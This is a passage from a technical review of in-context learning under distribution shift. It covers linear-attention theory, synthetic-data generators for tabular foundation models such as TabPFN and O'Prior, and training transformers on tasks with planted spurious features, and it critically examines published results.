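Zhang and colleagues found that a single layer still fails when every training table has a newly drawn covariance matrix, at least for uncorrelated features with random variances. The layer can store only one multiplier per feature, and no single multiplier suits all variances. For long tables, the best multiplier is the average of the squared variance divided by the average of the cubed variance.

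If the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, these averages are 2 and 6, so the multiplier is 1/3. A feature with variance 3 then gets the correct weight, one with variance 1 gets a third of it, and one with variance 6 gets double. On average, the prediction is a third of the true value. The compromise favors features with large variances because errors on those add the most to the loss.

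Varied training still helps this layer considerably. With unlimited support rows, its squared error on such tables is a third of the label's variance. A layer trained with all variances fixed at 1 would have an error of three times the label's variance, which is worse than predicting zero for every row. A single linear layer can therefore reduce this error, although the theorem shows that it cannot eliminate it.

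Larger networks came closer to handling covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on tables with 20 features and 40, 70 or 100 support rows. Some networks trained only on uncorrelated features with variance 1, and others on features with variances drawn from an exponential distribution. The test tables used variances from the same exponential distribution, multiplied by 1, 4 or 9. The networks trained on the fixed covariance succeeded at a factor of 1 and failed at 4 and 9. Those trained on varied covariances did better on the high-variance tables, but did not match least squares at a factor of 9.

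### Two experiments with exact answers for comparison

In the same year, Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, tested a task in which the weight vector is always one of a short fixed list, for example of five or 20 vectors. The exact Bayesian prediction multiplies the query row by a weighted average of the listed vectors:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-R_j/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-R_j/2\sigma^2}}$$

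Here R_j is the sum of squared errors that vector j makes on the support rows, and σ² is the noise variance. The feature distribution does not appear in the formula, so the formula stays optimal when that distribution changes.

A 12-layer transformer trained on tables with 20 standard normal features predicted almost as well as this formula. Pathak and colleagues then multiplied all features, in both support and query rows, by 0.33, 0.5, 2 or 3. The network was somewhat robust to the first three factors but not to 3. The exact formula was less sensitive to the scaling.

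Larger features make it easier to identify the right vector. Suppose the list contains only the weights 1 and −1, the noise variance is 1, and there is one support row. If its feature and label are both 1, the correct weight has a probability of 0.88. If both are 3, the probability exceeds 0.9999999. The network therefore failed on tables that contained more information about the rule, which suggests that it approximates the formula poorly outside the training range. Pathak and colleagues also proved that some transformer computes the formula exactly, so the failure is not inherent to the architecture.

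Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, tried the remedy of varied covariances on a deep transformer. It had to predict the label and also the uncertainty of that prediction. For each training sequence, they drew the variance of every feature uniformly between 0 and 2. A comparison network saw only variances of 1. The four test distributions, all with eight features, differed from both kinds of training:

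- uncorrelated features that all have a variance of 4
- uncorrelated features with variances of 8, 4, 2.7 and so on down to 1
- uncorrelated features with variances of 8, 2, 0.9 and so on down to 0.125
- the second distribution after a random rotation, which makes the features correlated

The network trained on varied variances predicted both the label and the uncertainty with lower error in all four cases. Liu and colleagues measured error as the distance from the Bayes-optimal prediction, so the comparison measures only how closely each network approximates that prediction. The improvement extended beyond the training range, which included no variance above 2 and no correlated features except by chance. The results appear only as curves and cover one small family of linear tasks.

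Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that close approximation does not guarantee robustness. In training, noise levels always came from one set of intervals for tables with positive weights and from another for tables with negative weights. The test tables swapped the two sets. After about 20,000 training steps, the network assigned the noise to the right set in 80 per cent of the swapped tables. With further training this share kept falling, while accuracy on tables like the training ones stayed the same.

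A Bayesian who assumed this generator would assign zero probability to the swapped combinations, so longer training moved the network towards that error. In-distribution accuracy did not reveal this. More training can therefore help when the problem is poor approximation, but it can do harm when the generator is wrong.

### What theory from 2025 and 2026 changed

Later theory showed that new weight vectors can do harm when the training vectors cover only some directions. Zhang and colleagues, who found no harm, had trained on vectors pointing in all directions. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, restricted the training vectors to an r-dimensional subspace and tilted the test vectors away from it by an angle θ. Even with unlimited rows, a single linear layer then has a squared error of r sin²θ plus the noise variance. With r = 5,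 a tilt of 30 degrees adds 1.25 and a tilt of 90 degrees adds 5, the same error as always predicting zero.

If half the training vectors come from one subspace and half from another perpendicular to it, long enough tables can make the extra error as small as desired at every angle in between, even though no training vector lies between the subspaces. GPT-2 models behaved the same way. One trained on three cosine functions separately also learned mixtures of them, while one trained on a single cosine did not. On this evidence, a generator's rules must together span the new rules that the network will meet, but they need not include every one.

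The theorem's other limitation, the single layer, was the subject of Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*. In their model, each layer of linear attention performs one step of gradient descent on the support rows. When all training tables share one covariance matrix Σ, training adapts the steps to that matrix and extra layers bring no benefit on long tables. On a table with a different covariance Σ′, the squared error of a network with L layers is

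$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}} = \operatorname{tr}\, \Omega' \left[(I - \Sigma^{-1}\Sigma')^L\right]^\top \Sigma' \,(I - \Sigma^{-1}\Sigma')^L$$

where Ω′ is the covariance of the new weight vectors. For one feature, this is the label's variance times (1 − r)^(2L), where r is the new variance of the feature divided by its training variance. The table gives the error as a percentage of the label's variance, so that always predicting zero would score 100 per cent.

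| Feature in the new table | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same variance as in training | 0% | 0% |
| Values half as large | 56% | 10% |
| Variance 1.5 times as large | 25% | 0.4% |
| Values twice as large | 900% | 656,100% |

Greater depth therefore reduces the damage from mild changes but greatly increases it once the variance more than doubles, because each step then overshoots by more than the last. Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula by gradually rotating the covariance matrix. The error rose with the rotation at every depth.

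When each training table instead has its own randomly rotated covariance, training produces a general method, ordinary gradient descent on the support rows. Adding layers improves this method even with unlimited rows. For the exponential variances that Zhang and colleagues used, a version of this model with identical layers has an error of 33 per cent of the label's variance with one layer, 21 per cent with two and 14 per cent with four. Varied training therefore repairs the failure, but only gradually and only in deep networks.

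*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) generalises this model and clarifies why depth matters. With L layers of linear attention, the output is a polynomial of degree at most L in the covariance of the support rows. Least squares uses the inverse of that covariance. No polynomial equals the inverse over a range of variances, but a higher degree, and so more layers, allows a closer approximation.

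*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that a linear-attention model can have lower error on another distribution than on the one it was trained on. For weight vectors of the same overall size, the error is lowest when they all lie in a single direction that training covered well. A small or even negative shift gap in a robustness test can therefore mean that the shifted tables were easier.

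### From linear tasks to tabular models

Simple preprocessing removes the scaling failure. The small TabPFN variant in the O'Prior experiments divides every feature by its standard deviation in the support rows, so a table with values three times as large gives the network the same input. This does not correct for correlations, since both features in the example above already had a variance of 1. The network has to learn that correction from tables with different correlations. SCM generators produce such tables even without deliberate shift, because each random graph leads to different correlations. Current tabular models also have many nonlinear layers, so the single-layer theorem is a poor guide to their limits.

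In the GPT-2 experiments, the error also jumped when a test table had more support rows than the training tables. This failure was probably an artifact of the architecture. Zhang and colleagues suspected the encoding of row positions. Liu and colleagues later removed that encoding and trained a network on tables of at most 44 rows, and its uncertainty estimates stayed close to optimal on tables of up to 100 rows. The small TabPFN variant has no such encoding.

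The tolerance of shifted query rows is the result least likely to carry over, because it depends on the rule being linear. Support rows from any region determine a linear rule everywhere, but they give little information about how a curve continues outside that region. TabPFN, for example, made large errors when continuing a sine wave, as described in the previous section. Simulations of covariate shift with TabPFN are therefore better evidence on this point than the linear theorems.

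In all the training experiments, the feature distribution varied from table to table but was the same for the support and query rows within each table. The experiments therefore support making artificial tables more diverse. They did not test whether shifting the query rows away from the support rows during training, as O'Prior does, adds any benefit.

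## Experiments that change only the generator

The O'Prior study trained the same network with and without shifted query rows in its artificial tables, a comparison the linear experiments lacked. Adding shift raised most scores on ordinary held-out rows of real tables when the rest of the generator was simple, and lowered all of them when it was richer. Neither result shows whether the network became more robust, because the study did not test it under shift. Three other studies that one might cite on this question also lack such a test.

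### The O'Prior ablation

Bouadi and colleagues varied only the generator and kept the architecture, optimizer and training budget fixed. For each generator, they trained nanoTabPFN, the simplified TabPFN described earlier, on 40,000 artificial tables with 512 to 1,024 rows and 3 to 50 features. Each training run had 10,000 steps of four tables each.

They then scored every network on held-out rows of real classification tables, 21 from the benchmark TabArena and 31 smaller ones from OpenML-CC18. The total of 52 is slightly too high, since four datasets appear in both benchmarks, and the appendix lists only 27 of the 31 from CC18. The scores are accuracy, ROC-AUC and F1. With two classes, ROC-AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random positive row above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines the share of a class's rows that the network finds with the share of its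 predictions of that class that are right. They average F1 over classes, so neglecting a rare class lowers it sharply.

Three of the twelve generators came from earlier models. The other nine were versions of O'Prior, assembled from these parts:

- **Basic SCMs:** each table uses one family of functions, such as small neural networks, decision trees or Gaussian processes.
- **Hybrid SCMs:** a single table combines several families, with the outputs of one feeding into another.
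- **Realism, moderate or strong:** the generator adds skewed columns, missing values, noisy labels and similar irregularities.
- **Shift:** the generator adds the four disturbances whose equations appear above, namely latent confounding, shortcut columns, affine changes and drift.
- **Curriculum:** training starts with mild settings and moves to hard ones.

| Generator | TabArena ROC-AUC | TabArena F1 | CC18 ROC-AUC | CC18 F1 |
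|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TabPFN | 0.576 | 0.372 | 0.519 | 0.311 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.384 | 0.575 | 0.314 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.791 | 0.523 | 0.724 | 0.444 |
| Basic SCMs | 0.788 | 0.556 | 0.741 | 0.493 |
| Hybrid SCMs | 0.834 | 0.615 | 0.823 | 0.579 |
| Basic and hybrid SCMs | 0.832 | 0.588 | 0.831 | 0.591 |
| Basic SCMs, moderate realism | 0.810 | 0.570 | 0.797 | 0.547 |
| Basic SCMs, strong realism | 0.832 | 0.614 | 0.813 | 0.585 |
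| Basic and hybrid SCMs, strong realism | 0.830 | 0.614 | 0.801 | 0.540 |
| Basic SCMs, shift | 0.801 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 0.502 |
| Basic and hybrid SCMs, shift | 0.819 | 0.573 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
| All parts, with curriculum | 0.819 | 0.583 | 0.825 | 0.569 |

Training on the complete O'Prior gives a ROC-AUC 0.028 higher than training on TabICLv2's generator on TabArena, and 0.10 higher on CC18. But the complete O'Prior does worse on all six measures than the plain mixture of basic and hybrid SCMs, which includes neither realism nor shift. Most of the improvement over older generators therefore comes from more varied SCMs.

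### What the shift module changed

Two pairs of generators differ only in the shift module. Two more pairs differ only in strong realism and help in interpreting the first two. The table gives the change in each score, in points.

| Part added | TabArena ROC-AUC | TabArena accuracy | TabArena F1 | CC18 ROC-AUC | CC18 accuracy | CC18 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, to basic SCMs | +1.3 | +0.4 | −1.6 | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
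| Shift, to basic and hybrid SCMs | −1.3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 | −6.4 |
| Strong realism, to basic SCMs | +4.3 | +2.4 | +5.9 | +7.2 | +6.4 | +9.2 |
| Strong realism, to basic and hybrid SCMs | −0.3 | +0.7 | +2.6 | −3.0 | −3.8 | −5.1 |

The shift module's effect changes sign depending on which generator it is added to. This conflicts with the conclusion in *Shaping the Prior* that SCM variety, realism and shift "each contribute independently" and that their gains are complementary, because an independent contribution should be roughly the same in any generator. The paper supports its conclusion with the comparison on basic SCMs and with the improvement in every score when hybrid SCMs are added to a generator with shift, but the second comparison measures the value of hybrid SCMs rather than shift. The paper does not discuss the comparison in which shift lowers all six scores.

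It is hard to say how much of this is chance, because the paper gives one score per condition, without repeated training runs or any measure of variance. The appendix adds only plots of generated data and lists of datasets. The six drops are also weaker evidence than six independent drops would be, because they all come from the same two networks. If one of those networks happened to train badly, all six scores would move together.

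The experiment also doesn't separate the four disturbances, although O'Prior has a switch for each and they reward different behavior. As the equations showed, latent confounding rewards a network for using confounded columns, which also helps on ordinary test rows, while reversed shortcuts reward caution, which doesn't help on those rows. The gain on basic SCMs could come entirely from confounding, or just from the extra variety the module adds to a narrow generator.

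In one case, TabArena with basic SCMs, ROC-AUC and accuracy rose while F1 fell. More cautious predictions could produce this pattern. Suppose 10 per cent of rows are positive and a network gives one row a probability of 0.6. If shift training halves the distance between that row's log-odds and those of the average row, the probability drops to 0.29 and the prediction becomes negative. Doing this to every row would leave the ranking and ROC-AUC unchanged, but the network would predict the rare class less often. The paper does not report calibration, so this explanation is a guess.

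### Small budget or learned caution

One of two plausible explanations for the losses on the richer generator is the small training budget. Every table with shift replaces one without it, and there are only 40,000 tables in total. TabPFN's second version trained on more than 3,000 times as many. With the original TabPFN generator, nanoTabPFN reached a ROC-AUC of only 0.519 on CC18, barely better than guessing, so it had hardly begun to learn. At this scale, the experiment mostly measures how quickly a small network learns from a generator's tables. Bouadi and colleagues give a similar reason for the mixed results of strong realism and expect those results to improve with more training.

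The other explanation is that the network learned from tasks with reversed shortcuts to rely less on shortcuts, which lowers i.i.d. accuracy however long training lasts. Repeating the comparison with a much larger training budget would help separate the two explanations, since only a loss caused by too small a budget should disappear.

Bouadi and colleagues argue that the module is "not primarily intended to improve average i.i.d. accuracy" and would probably rank higher in tests with shifted data, which they leave to future work. This is a reasonable defence of its lower scores on ordinary held-out rows, but it also means that higher scores there would not show that the module achieved its purpose. The abstract nevertheless reports improvements in "accuracy and robustness" and states that they are concentrated on irregular data, while the paper gives benchmark scores only as averages over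 each benchmark. The abstract of the version listed by ICML, *What You Pretrain On Matters*, makes neither claim but still states that each component contributes independently.

The researchers could have run a first robustness test without any new training, by altering columns in the query rows of the real tables and measuring how far the scores of each of the twelve existing networks fell.

Two further analyses in the paper also leave the question open. One compares artificial tables with four real ones, and finds that O'Prior's tables resembled the real ones more closely than TabICLv2's did in the correlations between columns, but less closely in the distributions of single columns. Such resemblance may be a poor guide to performance, as Davies and colleagues found for TabICL.

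The other analysis trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of the network's six layers. On the Segment dataset, the classifier's accuracy rose from 32 per cent at the first layer to 83 per cent at the last for the network trained on the complete O'Prior. At the last layer, accuracy was 55 per cent for an untrained network and 31 per cent for the one trained with the original TabPFN generator. The paper credits the shift module with discouraging "reliance on brittle shortcuts", but this analysis included no shifted data and no network trained on O'Prior without that module.

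### The curriculum result

For its curriculum, O'Prior defines an easy and a hard profile, each with its own ranges for settings such as the share of missing values and the strength of confounding. At training step s, the generator uses the mixture

$$G_s = (1 - \alpha(s))\, G_{\text{easy}} + \alpha(s)\, G_{\text{hard}}$$

where α rises from 0 to 1. If the easy profile allowed up to 10 per cent of values to be missing and the hard one up to 50 per cent, the limit halfway through would be 30 per cent. The idea is that a network should learn basic prediction before it meets misleading columns.

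The version with the curriculum did worse than several versions without one. Bouadi and colleagues attribute this to the fixed budget, since steps spent on easy tables leave fewer for hard ones. Their results fit this explanation poorly, because one of the versions that did better, the mixture of basic and hybrid SCMs, contains no realism or shift and so never drew a table from the hard profile.

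The experiment also doesn't compare the curriculum with a generator that has all the same parts but uses hard settings from the start, so it can't isolate the curriculum's effect. The closest match has basic and hybrid SCMs with strong realism, but no shift. The version with the curriculum scored lower than this one on all three TabArena measures and higher on all three CC18 measures. Because it added both shift and a curriculum, neither difference can be attributed to one of them alone.

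### Mitra's mixture of generators

*Mitra* (Zhang, Maddix and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) studied which generators are worth combining. The researchers compared one generator based on SCMs with five based on decision trees. Most of the tree-based ones fit trees to random data, then use those trees to label new rows. The researchers trained a separate network on each generator and tested it on tables from all six and on real tables.

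Used alone, the SCM generator gave the best results on real tables, with a ROC-AUC of 0.857. But the network trained on it reached only 0.751 on tables from a generator based on extremely randomized trees, while a network trained on those tables reached 0.871. Adding that generator to the SCMs closed this gap and raised the score on real tables to 0.866. Another tree generator did better alone than the one based on extremely randomized trees, but the SCM-trained network already predicted its tables well (0.960), and adding it to the SCMs raised the score on real tables only to 0.862.

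Harder artificial tables were not always more useful. Tables from the random-forest generator were difficult even for the network trained on them, which scored 0.761. That network also had the lowest score of the six on real tables, 0.831. A shift module also makes artificial tables harder, but this result suggests that difficulty alone is no reason to expect a benefit.

As with O'Prior, adding more parts eventually stopped helping. The best combination, of three generators, scored 0.870, and all six scored 0.868. Zhang, Maddix and colleagues kept all six because the full mixture did better when few support rows were available. Performance levelled off after about 37 million training tables, more than 900 times O'Prior's budget. Mitra is a larger network than nanoTabPFN, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that training in O'Prior's comparisons stopped very early.

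Mitra's training draws support and query rows at random from the same table, and its evaluation uses standard benchmarks with ten-fold splits. When a network is tested on another generator's tables, the distribution changes between the training tables and the test tables, as in most of the linear experiments, but the support rows within each table still represent the query rows. The study therefore supports using varied generators but provides no evidence about deliberate shift.

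### Causal structure added after training

The synthetic data in *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (Tugnoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2026) are tables that the trained TabPFN produces, for example to replace confidential patient records. TabPFN produces the tables one column at a time, predicting each column from the earlier ones. The study did not change the generator that TabPFN learned from.

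The order in which TabPFN generates columns can create false correlations. Suppose two independent causes share an effect, and TabPFN generates the effect first. Given the effect, the causes are related, since if one is absent the other becomes more likely. If TabPFN's predictions were exact, the causes would still be uncorrelated in the finished table, but small errors do not cancel out and leave a correlation. In a four-variable test with 20 rows of real data, two independent columns had an average correlation of −0.15 in the generated data. When Tugnoli and colleagues supplied the true causal graph and had TabPFN predict each column only from its direct causes, the correlation was 0.004.

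TabPFN was trained on SCM tables but still needed to be given the causal structure. Across seven simulated datasets and five sample sizes, supplying the true graph significantly improved the correlations in 24 of 35 cases and worsened them in 2. A graph estimated from the data gave no significant improvement and worsened the correlations in 7 cases.

Tugnoli and colleagues also checked whether the generated tables preserved the effect of a treatment. In the four-variable test with 20 rows, using the true graph cut the median error from 1.23 to 0.19. The rows given to TabPFN and the test rows both came in equal parts from the two arms of a simulated experiment, so the distribution did not shift between them. None of these results concerns predicting labels in a changed population.

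### RAD-TFM's adversarial choice of generator

Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2026), in *RAD-TFM*, describe their method as robust training, but they mean robustness to the choice of generator settings. They start from a trained TabPFN and repeat two stages:

1. Freeze the network and search through 100 settings of the generator. For each setting, draw 20 tables and measure how much higher the network's loss is than that of the best conventional model, such as XGBoost or a random forest.
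2. Train the network on new tables, drawing more of them from the settings where this gap is large.

Without the comparison in the first stage, the search would favor tables with random labels, which no model can predict. The weight of setting i in the second stage is

$$q_i \propto p_i\, e^{\eta \delta_i}$$

where δ_i is the gap and p_i is higher for settings whose tables resemble real ones from the intended field. With η = 10, a gap of 0.2 multiplies a setting's weight by 7.4 relative to a setting without a gap.

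The method raised TabPFN's average ROC-AUC over six benchmarks from 0.878 to 0.885, using at most 90,000 additional tables per run. Choosing settings by the gap alone, without matching them to real tables, gave 0.882. Peroni and colleagues also report a lead of 10.8 points over the strongest competitor on one benchmark, but this is on a normalized scale that sets the worst model on each table to 0 and the best to 1. On the ordinary scale, TabPFN's score on that benchmark rose from 0.802 to 0.819. An earlier version, *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), reported a gain of up to 6 per cent on the normalized scale.

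The search covers 16 settings, including the number of features, the noise and the share of missing values. None of them controls confounding, shortcuts or differences between support and query rows. The benchmarks used their standard splits.

The test closest to temporal drift used 64 tables of daily exchange rates, which the original generator could not imitate. Training on that generator's tables left the ROC-AUC unchanged at 0.660. The ROC-AUC rose to 0.665 after the researchers added an SCM in which values depend on earlier values. They conclude that reweighting a generator cannot make up for a mechanism it lacks. But values can depend on earlier ones without any drift, and none of the settings they list for the new SCM makes the process itself change. They also do not say that the test rows came from later dates than the training rows.

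Adding reversed shortcuts to the search would probably not be enough to make the method target them. The conventional models learn from the same support rows as the network, so they follow the same shortcuts. If the network and XGBoost both relied on a shortcut that had reversed, both would have a high loss, so the measured gap could be close to zero and the search would skip the table. Peroni and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is only a lower bound on the true gap. Since a researcher can record which columns the generator planted as shortcuts, one remedy would be to add a comparison model fitted without them.

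## Training on tasks with planted shortcut features

In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) tested networks on data where a shortcut had failed, which the O'Prior study did not do. Working mostly with images, they trained in-context predictors on tasks in which a misleading feature predicts the label in the support rows but not in the query rows, and then measured worst-group accuracy. The networks came to rely much less on the shortcut used in training. The training brought little measurable benefit against other shortcuts, and the networks failed almost completely when a new shortcut was strong. The figures used here come from the revised version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2026, which adds a language task.

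### Waterbirds and its four groups

The main dataset is Waterbirds, in which the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Its makers pasted pictures of birds onto pictures of landscapes so that the background usually matches the bird. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) gives the make-up of the training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
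|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 73% | 4% |
| Waterbird | 1% | 22% |

The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 images. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95 per cent of the training images but wrong on every image in the two small groups. For testing, Harutyunyan and colleagues drew queries equally from all four groups. On these queries, the background classifier would score 50 per cent overall, with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

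They used an existing image network called DINOv2 to turn every image into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Each image becomes a row containing these numbers and a label, and the predictor reads support and query rows much as TabPFN does. This differs from the bank example in that the background has no column of its own and can affect many of the 768 numbers.

### Why ordinary training sequences fail

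The usual way to train an in-context predictor on such data is to draw a few hundred images, put them in a sequence with their labels, and have the network predict each label from the images and labels before it. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a transformer with 80 million parameters on two million such sequences of about 512 images. They split each sequence evenly between two classes and drew 10 per cent of each class's images from its minority group, or about 25 images per sequence.

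The trained network ignored the support images. Its worst-group accuracy was 87.0 per cent with four of them and 84.8 per cent with 512. Every sequence had the same task, so the network could store the difference between landbirds and waterbirds in its weights. In the Bayesian formula, this generator can draw only one process φ, so the support rows add no information about φ. SCM generators don't have this problem, because they draw a new task for every table.

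Using the background also lowered the network's loss, because all the images in a sequence came from the same biased training set. The background was therefore as informative about the labels to be predicted as about the labels already shown.

### Changes to the training sequences

To stop the memorising, Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the 768 columns, using a new random order for each sequence and the same order for all images within it. If column 12 usually reflects the shape of the bill, that information might be in column 305 in one sequence and column 41 in the next. The network can find it only by checking which columns correlate with the labels in the support rows. They had first tried random rotations of the embeddings, but computing new rotations during training was slow. Using 10,000 stored rotations gave fewer than 50 million distinct examples, which the network could still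 partly memorise.

They changed the queries so that using the background was no longer rewarded. The support images keep the correlation between bird and background, but the query comes from each of the four groups with equal probability. For a network that handles one query row at a time, this is equivalent to reversing the shortcut in half of all tables. This is the q = 0.5 case worked out above, where the best rule ignores the shortcut.

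Changing only the last image of the sequence is not enough, because the network also predicts the labels of all the earlier images, and the background still helps with those. When Harutyunyan and colleagues tried this, the network was robust with the full number of support images, but with fewer it behaved like a network trained the ordinary way. Giving the last prediction more weight in the loss did not help.

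They therefore placed a query after every support example, so that a sequence runs image, label, query, image, label, query and so on. The loss counts only the predictions for queries. Two adjustments keep the extra queries from influencing the rest of the sequence. One is the attention mask, which determines what each token (item in the sequence) can read:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i < j \\ 0 & \text{if } i > j \text{ and } j \text{ is a multiple of } 3 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

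Token i can read token j if M_ij is 1. Every third token is a query, and the mask hides it from all tokens except itself. For example, the query at position 6 can read tokens 1, 2, 4 and 5 and itself, but not the query at position 3. The other adjustment gives each query the same position number as the support image after it, so the numbering continues as if the queries were absent. One sequence then trains the network for every number of support images from 1 to 512.

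Two further changes are optional. The first gives the network group labels by attaching a code for the background, as well as the class, to each support image. The network can then compare landbirds and waterbirds on the same background, where the background cannot distinguish them. This also avoids the ambiguity that Lin and colleagues proved for unlabelled mixtures, but someone has to supply the background labels for every new task.

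The other optional change replaces a random quarter of the queries with images that already appeared among the support examples. The sequence then contains the correct answer, so the network only has to look it up. Harutyunyan and colleagues hoped this would encourage induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of an item and copy what followed it. In typical runs, the loss started to fall after about 3,000 training steps instead of about 10,000.

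### Results on the shortcut used in training

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared their networks with three conventional methods, each of which had to learn from the support images alone. Nearest neighbor gives the query the label of the most similar support image. Ordinary training fits a classifier that minimises the average loss. GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst off:

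$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \ell(\theta; x, y) \mid g \,\right]$$

θ denotes the classifier's weights, ℓ its loss on an image x with label y, and g the group. In ordinary training, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data gets 1 per cent of the weight in the average loss, so the classifier can do badly on that group with little effect on the average. Under GroupDRO that group can dominate the loss, but the method requires a group label for every training example.

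The table shows worst-group accuracy with 512 support examples. The in-context networks in each column trained on that column's dataset.

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequences | 84.8% | 82.0% | 26.2% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary sequences, shuffled columns | 92.6% | 77.5% | 26.0% | 87.5% |
| Balanced queries | 86.9% | 82.1% | 27.5% | 86.9% |
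| Balanced queries, shuffled columns | 92.0% | 90.2% | 68.5% | 87.7% |
| Balanced queries, shuffled columns, group labels | 93.1% | 91.4% | 69.6% | 87.7% |
| Nearest neighbor | 93.4% | 71.2% | 37.8% | 86.5% |
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 75.7% | 49.9% | 87.6% |
| GroupDRO | 91.1% | 86.9% | 61.5% | 87.2% |

On Waterbirds itself, the balanced queries made no difference once the columns were shuffled. The background was a weak shortcut because DINOv2 embeddings encode the object in a picture better than its surroundings. A linear classifier recovered the background from the embeddings only about 82 per cent of the time.

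Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore built a harder version of Waterbirds, called Waterbirds-severe. They added a fixed vector, equal in length to the average embedding, to the embeddings of images with one background and subtracted it from the embeddings of images with the other. A linear classifier could then recover the background every time. On this version, balanced queries raised worst-group accuracy from 77.5 to 90.2 per cent.

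The gain was even larger on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. Sex is the shortcut, since blond men made up only 5 per cent of the support examples. In MultiNLI, the language task, the network must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the shortcut. Even ordinary training reached 87.6 per cent there, so the shortcut seems to have done little harm, and this column is weak evidence about the method.

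The comparisons on Waterbirds-severe and CelebA are the clearest evidence so far that shifting the query rows in training reduces reliance on a shortcut. The researchers kept the network and the number of training sequences fixed, averaged five training runs, and tested on queries where the shortcut failed. The gains of 13 and 42 points were several times the variation between runs. The method also depends on the network using its support rows. Without shuffled columns, balanced queries gained at most about three points. The network then behaves like a classifier trained on reweighted data, and a large network can fit all the training images whatever their weights.

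The lead over GroupDRO is less informative because GroupDRO saw only the 512 support images of each test, while the in-context network had already trained on millions of sequences from the same dataset, with known backgrounds. Harutyunyan and colleagues rotated the embeddings at test time to check whether the network relied on memorised images, and the results did not change. But the network could still have learned in advance what kind of feature to ignore. A larger network did worse on CelebA, at 55.5 per cent instead of 68.5, with large differences between runs. The researchers suspect they should have retuned the training settings for it.

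### What the networks had learned to ignore

The same researchers then took the network trained on ordinary Waterbirds tasks and tested it on tasks it had not practised. They found that it had learned to ignore backgrounds only as they appear in that dataset. Waterbirds-severe has the same birds, labels and landscapes, but the background appears in the embedding as a large added vector. On these tasks the network classified 100 per cent of the majority groups correctly and 0 per cent of the minority groups, exactly as a classifier that used only the background would.

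When the researchers swapped the roles of bird and background, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the shortcut, overall accuracy was 54.4 per cent and worst-group accuracy 9.3 per cent. Even with equal groups, where nothing in the support images was misleading, the network named the background correctly only 58.5 per cent of the time. The accuracy of linear classifiers trained to read the background from the network's activations fell from the first layer to the last, so the network was removing background information whether or not the task required it.

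In other respects the network did learn from its support rows. Swapping the two class labels at test time lowered overall accuracy by only about 2 points, although the labels had kept the same meaning throughout training. On new tasks without shortcuts, its accuracy was 99.7 per cent on pairs of bird species and 98.5 per cent on pairs of amphibian and mammal species, so a developer who tested it only on such tasks would have concluded that it generalised well.

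### Grafted shortcuts

A network that has seen only one shortcut has no reason to learn how to find others. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore wrote a program that plants a different shortcut in every task. It uses iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. Of its 5,089 categories, 239 had at least 500 images. The researchers held out 48 of these for testing, including all the amphibians and mammals, and used the other 191 for training. The program builds a task as follows:

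1. Pick two training categories at random and take 200 images of each as support examples.
2. Draw a number k between 0 and 199, then choose k of the 768 columns at random.
3. In 10 per cent of the images of each category, overwrite the chosen columns with values from images of the other category.
4. Draw queries from the remaining images and do the same to 50 per cent of them.

The researchers call the third step grafting. If the categories are cats and dogs, the program gives a few cats some dog features and a few dogs some cat features. The grafted columns match the image's category in 90 per cent of the support examples but only half of the queries. Unlike O'Prior's planted columns, grafted columns contain real differences between two categories, so they should be harder to recognise as artificial. The program also records which images it altered, so nobody has to add group labels by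 hand.

The networks trained on four million of these tasks. Because the categories change from task to task, the table gives accuracy on the altered images for iNaturalist and worst-group accuracy for the other two datasets. There are 400 support examples for iNaturalist and 256 for the others.

| Method | New iNaturalist categories | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries, shuffled columns | 98.2% | 89.7% | 0.0% |
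| Balanced queries, original column order | 94.9% | 84.6% | 63.8% |
| Balanced queries, shuffled columns | 98.6% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, with group labels and repeated examples | 99.1% | 92.2% | 2.3% |
| Nearest neighbor | 98.8% | 92.0% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary training | 98.4% | 88.1% | 65.4% |
| GroupDRO | 99.0% | 89.8% | 78.6% |

The best network did well on categories it had never seen and nearly matched the networks trained on Waterbirds, which reached about 92.5 per cent with the same number of support images. The program had never produced birds pasted onto landscapes, so the network's ability carried over to a dataset built in a different way.

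It is harder to tell whether its resistance to shortcuts carried over, because neither test was demanding. Nearest neighbor, which has no protection against shortcuts, came within 0.3 points of the best network on both. With shuffled columns, balanced queries improved scores by only 0.3 to 0.4 points over ordinary queries, and on Waterbirds the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the remaining improvement on Waterbirds came from group labels and repeated examples.

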